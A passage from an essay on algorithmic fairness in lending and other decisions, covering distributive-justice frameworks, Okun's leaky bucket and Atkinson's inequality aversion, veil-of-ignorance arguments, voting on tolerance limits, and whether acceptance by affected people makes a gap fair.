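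Computer scientists and philosophers in Switzerland and Italy have tried to turn the distributive views into tests for algorithms. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) breaks the task into six questions: how the decision-maker benefits, how the people subject to its decisions benefit, which groups to compare, who has a claim to the benefit, what pattern the benefits should follow, and how much the decision-maker should give up to achieve that pattern.

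The companion paper by Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, supplies the formulas. For one person, the benefit is

u = w₁₁dy + w₁₀d(1 − y) + w₀₁(1 − d)y + w₀₀(1 − d)(1 − y)

where d is 1 if the lender approves the loan and y is 1 if the person would repay it. The four weights are the values of the four possible results. As an illustration, Hertweck and colleagues give 10 points to a borrower who repays, −5 to one who defaults, −1 to a good borrower whom the bank refuses, and 0 to a refused applicant who would have defaulted.

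With these numbers, the lender that approved 40% of one group and 32% of the other gives an average benefit of 3.10 points to the first group and 2.48 to the second. If only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, the gap disappears. The average among them is 6.70 points in both groups because their miss rates are the same. Hertweck and colleagues call the feature that determines who has a claim the "claim differentiator", and a luck egalitarian would use people's choices for this.

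The next step is the pattern. If U₁ and U₂ are the average benefits of people with the same claim in each group, Baumann and colleagues' criteria come to this:

- Equality: U₁ = U₂
- Difference principle (maximin): make the smaller of U₁ and U₂ as large as possible
- Priority: make k × the smaller + the larger as large as possible, with k above 1
- Sufficiency: U₁ ≥ t and U₂ ≥ t, where t is the minimum

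Standard fairness measures are special cases of the first line. Requiring equal selection rates, for example, amounts to counting every approval as 1 and every refusal as 0, and giving everyone the same claim. This can cause serious harm when a positive decision is bad for the person who receives it. Baumann and colleagues imagine a cancer drug that helps patients only if they have at least a 50% chance of avoiding severe side effects. If a smaller share of minority patients meets that threshold, equal treatment rates would mean giving the drug to minority patients whom it would probably hurt.

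The priority formula is less faithful to Parfit than it looks. With two groups of equal size, it ranks policies exactly as the pluralist egalitarian's score does, with

w = (k − 1)/(k + 1)

A k of 6 gives a w of 0.71, which is why both switch from the wide policy to the middle one at the same point. The formula gives a group extra weight because it is worse off than the other group, a comparison Parfit thought irrelevant. A formula closer to Parfit's view would give less weight to each person's benefit as that person's own level rose, as the economist Anthony Atkinson's index of inequality does. The current formula still shares one advantage of Parfit's view, which is that using it never leads to levelling down, because w stays below 1 however large k is.

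Hertweck and colleagues say they have no theory for their sixth question, the sacrifice. In their example with German credit data, the bank earns 10% interest and loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults, so it profits only from applicants who are at least 91% likely to repay. By the benefit figures above, applicants gain from a loan if their chance of repaying is better than about 31%. Loans to applicants between those two figures help the applicants but lose the bank money, on average. Most of the policies with the best available trade-offs between profit and fairness would have put the bank out of business, and it would have to negotiate over the rest.

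### Averages and the people behind them

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi later found a problem with applying these patterns to group averages. Suppose 50 points is enough to live on. In one group, 95% of people have 51 points and 5% have 10, for an average just under 49. In another, 95% have 49 and 5% have 100, for an average of 51.6. The first group fails the sufficiency criterion above and the second meets it, although nearly everyone in the second has too little.

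Their solution is to separate two tests. Theories of justice, they argue, are mostly about individuals, and no real system will give every individual what the theory requires. The first test is therefore how close the system comes. The second is whether the failures fall more heavily on one group, which they call structural injustice. For sufficiency, the first test looks at the share of all people who have enough, and the second requires that share to be equal across groups:

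P(U > t | first group) = P(U > t | second group)

Both tests are necessary. If only 1% of each group has enough, the second test is satisfied even though almost everyone is in need. If 95% of a population has enough, the first test may be satisfied even if the other 5% make up the whole of one small group. The difference principle also ignores how outcomes are distributed between groups. Suppose six people, three from each of two groups, earn from €10 to €60 an hour. The lowest wage is €10 whether the groups alternate up the scale or one group holds the three worst-paid jobs, but only the second arrangement suggests unequal opportunities.

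Requiring equal shares brings back the risk of levelling down, because a developer could meet the requirement by pushing people in the better-off group below the line. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi therefore discuss an alternative that they credit to Mittelstadt and colleagues, which replaces equal shares with a minimum for every group:

P(U > t | group) > m, for every group

If more than 90% of each group must be above the line, one group can have 100% above it and another 91%. The minimum also limits the gap between groups, since no share can exceed 100%. With a minimum of 90%, the gap must be less than 10 points, and with a minimum of 50%, it could be almost 50. A high minimum can therefore keep the gap small, much as a tolerance limit would, without giving anyone a reason to make the better-off group worse off. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi leave open the choice between a minimum and equal shares,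 because someone who sees 100% and 91% as a sign of injustice will still want equal shares.

### One decision and a whole life

All these methods draw on theories that cover much more than single decisions. Rawls's principles apply to a society's basic institutions, and he and many others ask who is worse off over a whole life. A lending algorithm makes one decision, and Hertweck and colleagues' framework counts only the benefit or harm from that decision, not how well off people already were.

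This can reverse the verdict. Suppose that, apart from the loans, the first group stands at 545 points and the second at 600. The lender's policies then produce these totals:

| Policy | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 595 | 650 | 55 |
| Middle | 625 | 660 | 35 |
| Wide | 655 | 655 | 0 |

A strict egalitarian and a follower of the difference principle should now both choose the wide policy, because the first group is worse off in life. Both would have rejected it if they had considered only the loans.

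Hertweck and colleagues reply that an algorithm plays a role like that of a social institution. Baumann and colleagues add that a system used repeatedly distributes benefits across society. These arguments are convincing for a model that scores most of a country's borrowers, or for a health system's screening rule. They are less convincing for a small lender whose customers can go elsewhere, although many small disadvantages can add up if they keep falling on the same group. The framework could also be extended to give a loan more value when it goes to a group that has less, but this would require measuring how much less the group has.

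Parfit's work suggests a further reply. A Deontic egalitarian can hold that whoever hands out a benefit should do so fairly, without being responsible for every existing inequality. Parfit imagines a gust of wind that blows resources away from someone about to share them out and scatters them unequally. Some Deontic egalitarians would see no duty to correct the result, but they would still require a person to share the resources equally. A lender is in that person's position, so its decisions can be unfair regardless of how its applicants fare in the rest of their lives.

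The other reply is to judge some decisions by urgent need. Parfit considers a choice between treating a painful illness among rich people and paying for seaside holidays for poor people, when the holidays would do more good. Someone who chooses the treatment puts relieving suffering ahead of helping the people whose lives are worse overall. Parfit set this view aside because it isn't egalitarian, but he did not think it absurd. It fits a hospital better than a theory about lifetime advantage does, because a comfortable life doesn't reduce a patient's need for cancer screening.

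For lending, the Deontic reply seems the strongest, partly because lenders who each tried to correct inequality across whole lives could overcorrect. If five lenders each added 55 points to the first group's scores to offset the same 55-point disadvantage, that group would end up 220 points ahead. A government that can see people's incomes and adjust taxes and benefits is better placed to address inequality across whole lives, while a lender can more reasonably answer for the inequality its own decisions add.

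## How does social choice theory put a number on tolerance?

Parfit left to judgement how much more a benefit should count when it goes to someone worse off. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's interests or preferences into one decision, has ways to turn that judgement into a number. One is to ask how much of a benefit someone would let go to waste to move the rest from a richer person to a poorer one.

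### Okun's leaky bucket

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun imagined a plan to tax affluent American families, who had about $45,000 each, by $4,000 and give the money to families who had about $5,000. There were four poor families for every affluent one, so each would receive $1,000 if none of the money were lost. But Okun supposed that the money was carried in a leaky bucket, so some would be lost on the way. Reed College's *Arthur Okun and the "Leaky Bucket"* (2016) lists causes of the leak, including the cost of running the programme and the chance that both rich and poor would work less. Okun asked readers how large a leak they would accept before rejecting the plan. He told them that no answer could be right or wrong, and The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment* reports that his own answer was 60%. With a 60% leak, the affluent family loses $4,000 and each poor family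 gains $400.

Narrowing an algorithm's gap often involves a leak too. Shifting GetCalFresh's advertising budget to reach parity loses about 12 English-speaking applicants a day and gains 4 Spanish-speaking ones, a leak of two-thirds. Blank's *Can Equity and Efficiency Complement Each Other?* discusses transfers that lose little efficiency, such as those to people who cannot change their behaviour in response. A lender that finds an equally accurate model with a smaller gap is in a similar position, and anyone who cares about inequality at all should want it to switch.

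### Atkinson's index

Anthony Atkinson had already published a more general method in 1970. As Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) explain in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, he argued that no measure of inequality is purely statistical, because each one reflects a judgment about how much inequality matters. He made that judgment explicit as a single number, inequality aversion (ε), which measures how much total benefit one would give up for a more equal distribution.

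The method replaces an unequal distribution with the equal one that an observer would consider just as good. For n people with benefits b₁ to bₙ, the equivalent equal benefit is

[ (b₁^(1−ε) + … + bₙ^(1−ε)) / n ]^(1/(1−ε))

When ε is 1, the geometric mean replaces this formula. Atkinson's index is the fraction by which the equivalent falls below the average, 1 − equivalent/average, so an index of 0.20 means the observer would give up a fifth of the total to make everyone equal.

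Suppose a lender can choose between policy X, which gives two equal-sized groups average benefits of 80 and 40, and policy Y, which gives them 58 and 54.

| Inequality aversion | Equivalent for X | Equivalent for Y | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 56 | X |
| 1 | 56.6 | 56.0 | X |
| 2 | 53.3 | 55.9 | Y |
| Extremely high | Close to 40 | Close to 54 | Y |

With an aversion of zero, only the total matters. As aversion rises, the equivalent approaches the benefit of the worse-off group, which is all that counts under the difference principle. The verdict changes at an aversion of about 1.18.

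Few people have a view on whether their aversion is above 1.18, which is where the bucket helps. For a small transfer, an observer should accept any leak up to the point where

(richer person's benefit / poorer person's benefit)^ε = 1/(1 − leak)

*Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (Creedy, 2021) shows that if one person has twice as much as another, an aversion of 1 justifies a leak of up to 50%, while an aversion of 0.2 justifies only 13%. A person's aversion can also be inferred from the leak they would accept. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) shows that Okun's 60% implies an aversion of about 0.43, so Okun would apparently have chosen policy X.

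Other people's answers are harder to determine. Gaspar and colleagues describe a survey of 3,000 Finns by Pirttilä and Uusitalo, who asked about transfers from the best-paid tenth of earners to the worst-paid. Fewer than 30% supported a transfer if half the money would be lost, which puts the typical aversion below 0.5. But when the same people chose between whole distributions of income, most picked the least unequal, which implies an aversion of 3 or more. The first figure favours X and the second favours Y. The size of the loss also mattered surprisingly little, since more than 20% still supported the transfer when 98.5% of the money would be lost. Many respondents may have been saying whether they liked redistribution without weighing how much money it would lose.

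### A limit or a rate of exchange

Inequality aversion does not cap the gap. It sets a rate of exchange between total benefit and equality, so the gap it tolerates depends on how much closing it would waste. With a constant leak, a lender should keep moving benefits to the worse-off group until that group's benefit, divided by the other group's, reaches (1 − leak)^(1/ε):

| Leak | Aversion 0.5 | Aversion 1 | Aversion 2 |
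|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Two-thirds | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

If every approval counts as one unit of benefit, these figures are impact ratios. The four-fifths threshold matches an aversion of 1 only when the leak is 20%. Stopping at 0.80 implies an aversion of about 0.5 if the leak is 10%, and nearly 5 if it is two-thirds. A regulator that holds every employer to the same ratio therefore demands much greater sacrifices from some than from others.

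The two approaches differ most when closing a gap sacrifices either a lot of total benefit or very little. A 20-point limit rules out policy X no matter how much total benefit Y gives up, while an observer with an inequality aversion of 1 would keep X. Suppose instead that a lender can give the groups 60 and 45 or, with the same total, 53 and 52. Both policies pass the 20-point limit, so the limit gives the lender no reason to prefer the second, but anyone with an aversion above zero would choose it.

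A limit on the gap and Atkinson's index also respond differently to growth. If every benefit under policy X doubled, the gap would rise from 40 points to 80 and might break the limit, but the index would stay the same because it depends only on relative benefits. The equivalent never rises when some people lose and nobody gains, so maximising it cannot lead to levelling down. Minimising the index can, because leaving both groups with 40 would lower it to zero, its best possible value, even though the equivalent would fall from 56.6 to 40.

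One weakness is that the answer depends on what counts as zero. With an aversion of 2, the lender should choose Y. But if both groups already have 100 points from the rest of their lives, policy X gives them 180 and 140, and policy Y gives them 158 and 154. The equivalents are then 157.5 for X and 156.0 for Y, so the lender should choose X, even though the loans and the observer's aversion are the same. A limit of 20 points gives the same result either way. It also requires less information, because a regulator can check a gap in selection rates without deciding what a loan is worth.

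Atkinson's formula also has trouble representing people who want exact parity. As two groups get closer, an extra point for the worse-off group becomes worth hardly more than one for the better-off group, so even a small leak eventually makes further transfers not worthwhile. Many people in the food-aid survey chose parity despite a large leak. The formula can explain that choice only with a high aversion to inequality, and the more closely spaced the options, the higher the aversion must be.

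### Behind a veil of ignorance

Inequality aversion still needs a justification. One comes from imagining people choosing policies without knowing who they will be, which Rawls called the veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi had used the same idea in the 1950s and reached a different conclusion from Rawls's.

Harsanyi thought that a rational chooser behind the veil would assume an equal chance of being anyone. The value of a policy is then the average of everyone's utilities, as he argues in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*. If the figures for X and Y are utilities, X has the higher average, 60 to 56. Rawls saw "no objective grounds" for assuming equal chances, in a passage reproduced in course notes from Pomona College (2021). Without probabilities, he thought, the chooser should pick the policy whose worst position is better, which is Y, by 54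 to 40.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) replied that the veil is useful only with a satisfactory decision rule, and that Rawls's rule leads to absurd decisions. Someone who followed it in daily life would turn down an excellent job in another city because the flight there might crash. Rawls could answer that travellers know roughly how likely a crash is, whereas people behind the veil have no such knowledge. That answer is weaker for an algorithm than for a whole society, because a lender knows how many applicants are in each group and how they fare. Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances seems more natural here.

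Inequality can still matter under his conclusion. Utilities already include a person's attitude to risk, but if the figures for X and Y are benefits such as money, a cautious chooser might accept a lower average to avoid ending up with 40. Atkinson borrowed his formula from the theory of choice under risk, so the chooser's risk aversion can serve as ε. Gaspar and colleagues rightly warn against treating measured risk aversion as inequality aversion, since someone may insure their own house heavily and care little how other people's incomes compare.

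A small group also gets little protection when the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. If the second group makes up only 10% of applicants, a chooser behind the veil has a 90% chance of getting 80 points under policy X. Even with an aversion of 2, X is worth 72.7 and Y only 57.6. The chooser would need an aversion of about 7 to prefer Y.

### Training a classifier behind the veil

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, build this choice into an algorithm's training. They cite Rawls for the veil, but their rule is closer to Harsanyi's. A developer imagines being a randomly chosen person whom the algorithm will judge, and values each benefit b at b^α, where α is between 0 and 1 and a lower α means greater caution. Training then looks for the most accurate model whose average value is at least a chosen floor, τ:

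minimise prediction error, subject to average of b^α ≥ τ

For distributions with the same average benefit, this ranks models the same way as Atkinson's index with an aversion of 1 − α. When the averages differ, it can rank a less equal model higher. In one example from Heidari and colleagues, model A gives five people 0.8 each and model D gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. They prefer D because four people gain a good deal and one loses very little. Rawls's rule ranks A higher, and an observer using Atkinson's formula would need an aversion of about 65 to do the same.

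On COMPAS data, they assigned a benefit of 0 to people who wrongly got the unfavourable prediction, 1 to people with a correct prediction, and 1.5 to people who wrongly got the favourable one. With α at 0.8, the average value comes to

1 − share wrongly given the unfavourable prediction + 0.38 × share wrongly given the favourable one

A model therefore needs about 2.6 mistakes that help someone to make up for each mistake that harms someone, or about 4.5 with α at 0.5. In this setting, the attitude to risk determines that ratio.

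The formula ignores group membership, so the score would be the same even if every harmful mistake fell on Black defendants. In the experiments, raising the floor shrank the racial gaps in both error rates, but largely by giving more people the favourable prediction. The gaps reached zero once everyone got a prediction at least as favourable as the truth. A court could get the same equality by treating every defendant as low-risk. Accuracy fell as the floor rose. On data about neighbourhood crime, a high floor did not limit the difference between groups' average predictions, because the model met the floor by raising everyone's predictions.

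Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the dial run all the way to Rawls. The method minimises

(1/λ) × log( average of e^(λ × loss) )

where loss is the harm from each person's prediction. With λ near zero, this is the average loss, and as λ grows, it approaches the loss of the single worst-off person. Because it depends on differences between losses and not on ratios, it doesn't matter where zero lies. But a developer who turns λ up very high lets one unusual or badly recorded applicant shape the whole model. Rigobon also finds that more complex models can reduce both the average loss and the worst one, so a developer should look for such a model before settling on a trade-off.

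### Tolerance of one item

Fair division theory has its own form of tolerance, which comes from the goods being divided. A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. Such a division can be impossible when goods cannot be split. Suppose two sisters inherit three paintings that both value at 6, 5 and 4. However they divide them, one sister will envy the other.

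Envy-freeness up to one good, which the economist Eric Budish proposed in 2011, allows envy if removing one item from the envied share would end it. If the sisters take turns choosing, the first gets the paintings worth 6 and 4 and the second gets the one worth 5. The second sister's envy is acceptable because the first sister's share would be worth only 4 without its best painting. Giving one sister the paintings worth 6 and 5 would fail the test, because her share would still be worth 5 without the best one, while her sister's is worth 4. Taking turns always passes the test when the value of a share is the sum of the values of its items.

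Unlike a limit of 5 or 10 points, this tolerance has a rationale, which is that people put up with about as much unfairness as indivisible goods make unavoidable. But it does not transfer well to lending. If each applicant can get at most one loan, every possible allocation passes, because taking away the successful applicant's loan leaves nothing to envy. If the two groups are the claimants and all loans are worth the same, the test becomes extremely strict and allows a gap of only one loan. For the lender that approved 400 people in one group and 320 in the other, that is 0.1 percentage points.

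Full envy-freeness is no more useful here. De Raaij (2026) explains in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that it would require the lender to give every applicant the same chance of a loan, whether or not they could repay, because everyone wants the loan. It suits advertising better, because people want to see different things. Tokarski (2024) finds a similar problem with public benefits in *Equitable screening*. A government that screens people only by charging a fee, and must treat equally deserving people exactly alike, can only give everyone the same amount. Adding waiting times, which are a greater burden on rich people, lets it distinguish between people again. Some exact requirements that seem to need loosening may therefore be workable as they are if a second screening tool is added.

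### Combining different people's limits

Atkinson's method expresses one observer's values. Manski (2025) complains in *What is the general Welfare?* that economists have usually guessed at society's values instead of drawing them from the public. If people disagree, someone has to combine their views.

Suppose five people want tolerance limits of 2, 5, 5, 10 and 20 points, and each person likes a limit less the further it is from their own. The median, 5, beats any other limit in a two-way vote, because the three people who want 5 or less prefer it to any higher limit and the four who want 5 or more prefer it to any lower one. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median wins these votes whenever people's preferences have a single peak along one scale.

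The median also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. The person who wants 20 cannot move it from 5 with any answer, because the other four limits keep it there. The person who wants 2 could move it, but only by naming a limit above 5, which would push the median further from 2. With the mean, the person who wants 20 could raise the result from 8.4 to 16.4 by saying 60, or to exactly 20 by saying 78. The person who wants 2 could lower it by only 0.4, because a limit cannot go below zero. Averaging therefore favours people who want loose limits.

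Preferences may have more than one peak, however. Someone might prefer either a limit of 2 points or no limit to a limit of 20, because they think a limit of 20 would let companies advertise compliance without changing anything. With enough voters like that, the median limit can lose a majority vote.

### Several measures at once

The result also fails when people must set limits on more than one measure. Suppose three people each have a preferred pair of limits and judge any other pair by its straight-line distance from their own on a chart.

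| Person | Limit on selection-rate gap | Limit on miss-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 10 | 2 |
| Carla | 2 | 10 |

The medians are 2 and 2. But Ben and Carla both prefer limits of 6 and 6, which are closer to what they each want. Ana and Ben would then vote to replace those with 6 and 2, and Ana and Carla would vote to return to 2 and 2. Every pair of limits in this cycle loses to another, so whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that such cycles are typical with two or more dimensions, and that a series of majority votes can usually lead from any starting point to any other.

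Voting on each measure separately avoids the cycle, but it can produce a combination that nobody wanted. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 30%, and three people have these limits:

| Person | Selection-rate gap | Miss-rate gap | False-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 25 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each person is strict about two measures and lenient about the third. Any one person's limits would allow a useful algorithm, one that in both groups flags people for whom the event is true at least 50 percentage points more often than other people. The median limits are strict on all three measures. By Matsui Smola and Smola's minimum, the selection gap plus the larger error gap must be at least the difference in base rates times the separation between those two flagging rates, so the medians allow a separation of at most 20 points.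 All three people might prefer any one of their own proposals to the median limits.

A vote on inequality aversion would need only one number. For instance, everyone with an aversion above 1.18 prefers policy Y to X, and everyone below it prefers X, so the person with the median aversion is always on the winning side. But the voters would first have to agree on how much each outcome is worth to the people who get it, which may be as hard as agreeing on the limits.

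### When the median overrides the people harmed

Even on a single measure, the median does not account for how much is at stake for each person. Suppose 80 people belong to a group that the algorithm favours and want a limit of 10 points, while 20 belong to the group that it disadvantages and want a limit of 2. The median is 10, and it would still be 10 if all 20 demanded zero. If the looser limit would take six units of benefit from each of the 20 people and the stricter one would take one unit from each of the 80, choosing the median causes a loss of 120 units to avoid a loss of 80.

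The median is hard to manipulate because it ignores exaggerated claims, but this means it also ignores sincere claims of serious harm. One remedy is to take each group's median and use the lower of the two, which is 2 points here. Nobody gains by exaggerating under this rule either. But it lets each group tighten the limit for everyone, whether or not that group bears the harm, and the result depends on which groups get a median of their own.

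## Does acceptance by those affected make an outcome fair?

A vote on limits counts whatever limit a person names, regardless of how they came to accept it. That makes sense if acceptance can make a gap fair. Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants from one group and 32% from another, and everyone in the second group knows this and doesn't object. It is hard to see on whose behalf an outsider could still call the gap unfair.

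### The argument for yes

People affected by a decision know how it harms them, which selection rates don't measure. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that their answers imply only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detaining someone before trial. No existing risk tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Most research comparing these tools doesn't address how harmful detention is.

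If people understand a harm and accept it anyway, overruling them looks paternalistic. Members of the second group might prefer the lender's current cut-off because a lower one would lead to more defaults, which would raise interest rates for everyone who repays. A regulator that banned the gap for their sake would be treating them as poor judges of their own interests.

The regulator also cannot appeal to principles that everyone shares, because egalitarians, prioritarians and libertarians disagree about which gaps are unjust. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, and that they discover what they prefer only by choosing between particular policies. For him, the test of a good policy is that the decision-makers agree on it, even if they disagree about its purpose. Narayanan recommends this account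 to people who design algorithmic systems. If the test is applied to applicants instead of officials, their agreement is the best available reason to allow the gap.

Lindblom's argument supports legitimacy more than fairness. A candidate who loses an election can accept that the winner has a right to govern and still think the voters chose badly. The arguments from people's knowledge and against paternalism come closer to showing the gap is fair, but they hold only if people accepted it for reasons that deserve respect.

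### Wants that adapt to what is available

In the fable, a starving fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016) uses the story against utilitarians, who would see no loss in keeping the grapes from a fox who doesn't want them. The fox stopped wanting them only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his lack of interest can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls wants that form in this way adaptive preferences.

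The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were a particularly deprived group. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) discusses a woman at an Indian brick kiln who accepted lower pay than the men and no chance of promotion as simply the way things were.

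The same process could hide a gap in lending. Suppose 200 people in the second group, all of whom the lender would have refused, decide that loans are not for people like them and never apply. The lender then approves 320 of 800 applicants, or 40%, so its figures no longer show a gap and any complaints stop.

But adapting is not always a mistake. La Fontaine's version of the fable, which Elster quotes, ends by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. And if critics can dismiss any acceptance as adapted, they can ignore every answer they dislike. Elster's account suggests that a fairer check is to make the option available and see whether people still turn it down. If the lender offered those 200 people terms they could meet and most of them applied, their earlier lack of interest would be weak evidence that the outcome was fair.

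Nussbaum would guarantee everyone certain opportunities, whatever they say they want, but leave them free to decline. This largely answers the charge of paternalism, because offering someone a loan doesn't force them to borrow. But someone other than the people affected still has to decide which opportunities to guarantee.

### Defending a system that disadvantages you

People's acceptance of an outcome can depend on what they believe, as well as on how adaptation has changed what they want. According to system justification theory, people have a motive to see the existing order as fair, even when it disadvantages them. Jost and Banaji proposed the theory in 1994, partly to explain why members of disadvantaged groups sometimes share negative stereotypes of their own group. *A quarter century of system justification theory* (Jost, 2019) reviews the theory.

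The theory's boldest prediction, the status-legitimacy hypothesis, is that people at the bottom will, at least under some conditions, defend the system more than people at the top. Thinking well of themselves conflicts with thinking well of a society that ranks them low, and they can resolve this by deciding that the society is fair. If this were common, the second group's acceptance would be suspect because that group does worse.

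Jost and colleagues reported support for the hypothesis in 2003. Americans on low incomes, for example, were more likely than those on high incomes to say that large differences in pay are necessary to motivate people. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, keeps an online atlas of replications. Its entry on that paper, *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, lists one replication, which failed. That replication, *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* (Brandt, 2013), used American and international surveys of 151,794 people. On average, the relationship that the hypothesis predicts was either practically zero or reversed.

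Later studies found similar results. Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, surveyed 12,788 people in 30 countries and found that those who placed themselves higher in society saw the system as more legitimate. They tested whether conditions such as high inequality, a meritocratic culture or a stable hierarchy might reverse this relationship. Some conditions weakened it, but none reversed it. Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Examining Buchel et al.’s (2021) Test*, found that data that had seemed to support the hypothesis mostly contradicted it, although high inequality sometimes narrowed the difference between status groups.

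Some of the experimental evidence for the broader theory has also failed to replicate. In 2005 Kay and colleagues found that a threat to the social system led people to judge its winners and losers in ways that made the system look fairer. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* records that Kakimoto and colleagues tried the method in two preregistered experiments in Japan in 2026 and found no such effect in either.

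*The future of system justification theory* defends the theory by distinguishing three motives: to justify oneself, one's group and the system. On that view, poor people could have a motive to defend the system even if self-interest usually outweighs that motive. This is consistent with the surveys but makes the theory harder to test, because weak support for the system no longer counts against it.

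In the lender's case, a critic can't assume that disadvantaged applicants who accept the gap are deceiving themselves. Some may be, but as a group they seem less inclined than others to think well of the system. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) found that low-status Americans were more likely than high-status ones to notice where the system falls short of its own goals. People of all statuses endorsed its ideals mainly because they wanted a system that met them. So an applicant can agree that loans should go to people who will repay without accepting how this lender picks them.

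### Ignorance, self-interest and resignation

People can also accept a gap because they don't know it exists, or that the lender could have avoided it. Narayanan cites journalists who tested Retorio, a tool that scores job applicants from videos. The same video got a much higher score after the journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. An applicant who takes a rejection calmly because she thinks the tool measured her ability has not accepted being scored on details like these.

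Telling people the relevant facts would partly solve this problem. A regulator could take a random sample, show half of them the lender's figures and the best alternative model, and compare the two halves' answers. If the answers were much the same, ignorance would not explain the acceptance. A missing fact matters only if learning it would change people's minds, since nobody can know everything relevant.

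Even well-informed acceptance may come mostly from the people who gain. Suppose 90% of the lender's 720 approved applicants accept the gap, but only 30% of the 1,280 refused ones do. Overall, 52% accept it, although most of the refused applicants object. The survey by Brandt and colleagues suggests that this pattern is common for whole societies. Wang, Harper and Zhu's Mechanical Turk workers judged an algorithm largely by whether they had passed.

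Counting only the views of people who lose would exclude the self-interest of those who gain, but refused applicants have a stake too, and some will reject a sound refusal. Requiring every loser's consent would also give each of them a veto, and almost any way of allocating loans has losers. It is better to ask people for their reasons and discount those based only on self-interest, whether the person gained or lost.

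People may accept an unequal outcome because they are resigned to it, and this objection is the hardest to answer with better surveys. *Social position and economic system justification in Canada* suggests that people reject beliefs that justify the system only when the burden of doing so is low enough or the benefit is high enough. If challenging the system places a greater burden on marginalised people, they may be "oppressed into acceptance". The paper offers this as a hypothesis to explain conflicting findings. If it is correct, acceptance is least informative about fairness among people with the least power.

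Algorithms can take away people's option of going elsewhere without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Algorithmic Fairness* imagines a lender whose training data includes several people named Jamila who defaulted, so its model gives every Jamila a lower score. Creel and Hellman argue that such arbitrariness is not wrong in itself, since a Jamila refused by one bank can try another. It becomes a moral concern when every lender uses the same model, or different models trained on the same data, because she then cannot borrow anywhere, however many lenders there are.

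Defenders of acceptance can reply that it still counts when people have a real alternative, and that a formal say in the rules could partly make up for not having one. The first point seems right for a borrower who can choose among several independent lenders, but it does little for a defendant, who cannot take the case to a court with a different algorithm.

### What no one could reasonably reject

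Few applicants are at once well informed, impartial and free to leave. Opinion can also change as inequality changes, as Kerr found, or with hopes of catching up, as in the tunnel effect. One response is to ask what people would have good reason to refuse, rather than what they do accept. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory of right and wrong on that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes his test, under which an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement".

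Scanlon's wording addresses several of the objections. "Informed" excludes agreement that rests on ignorance, and "unforced" excludes resignation. The test is what people could reject, not what they do reject, so the silence of someone who has stopped wanting a loan doesn't show that the outcome is fair. Scanlon also uses no veil of ignorance. People know who they are, and they consider one another's interests because they want to be able to justify themselves to each other.

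Applying the test means comparing the burdens each principle places on individuals. If a principle burdens Ana, but every alternative would burden someone else more, Ana cannot reasonably reject it. Burdens include more than lost welfare. Someone can object to a rule that hands out benefits by race even if a lottery would have left her no better off, because the rule fails to respect her as a person.

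The lender refused 680 people in the second group. Of these, 560 would have defaulted, so they have little reason to complain about not getting a loan, though they might still object to how the lender judged them. The other 120 would have repaid, so they have a serious complaint. But the lender approved 70% of reliable borrowers in both groups, so each of the 120 has the same complaint as each of the 150 reliable borrowers it refused in the first group.

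The 8-point gap adds nothing to that complaint, because Scanlon lets people object only on their own behalf, and no individual suffers a difference between two groups' averages. His test therefore cannot produce a tolerance limit directly. It depends on what the lender did to each person and what it would have cost to do better. The encyclopedia's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a relevant complaint that Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. People in poor neighbourhoods who would repay have trouble showing that they differ from neighbours who would not. If a cheap check of rent payments would let them show this, they could reasonably reject a rule that allowed the lender to skip it.

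### Adding up complaints

Suppose a lower cut-off would approve 80 more applicants from the second group, of whom 20 would repay and 60 would default. By the values that Hertweck and colleagues assign to loans and refusals, approval instead of refusal leaves someone who repays 11 points better off and someone who defaults 5 points worse off. Leaving aside the lender's losses, whether the lower cut-off is justified depends on how one compares the repayers' complaint about being refused with the defaulters' complaint about being approved.

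| What one compares | For the lower cut-off | Against it | Better cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
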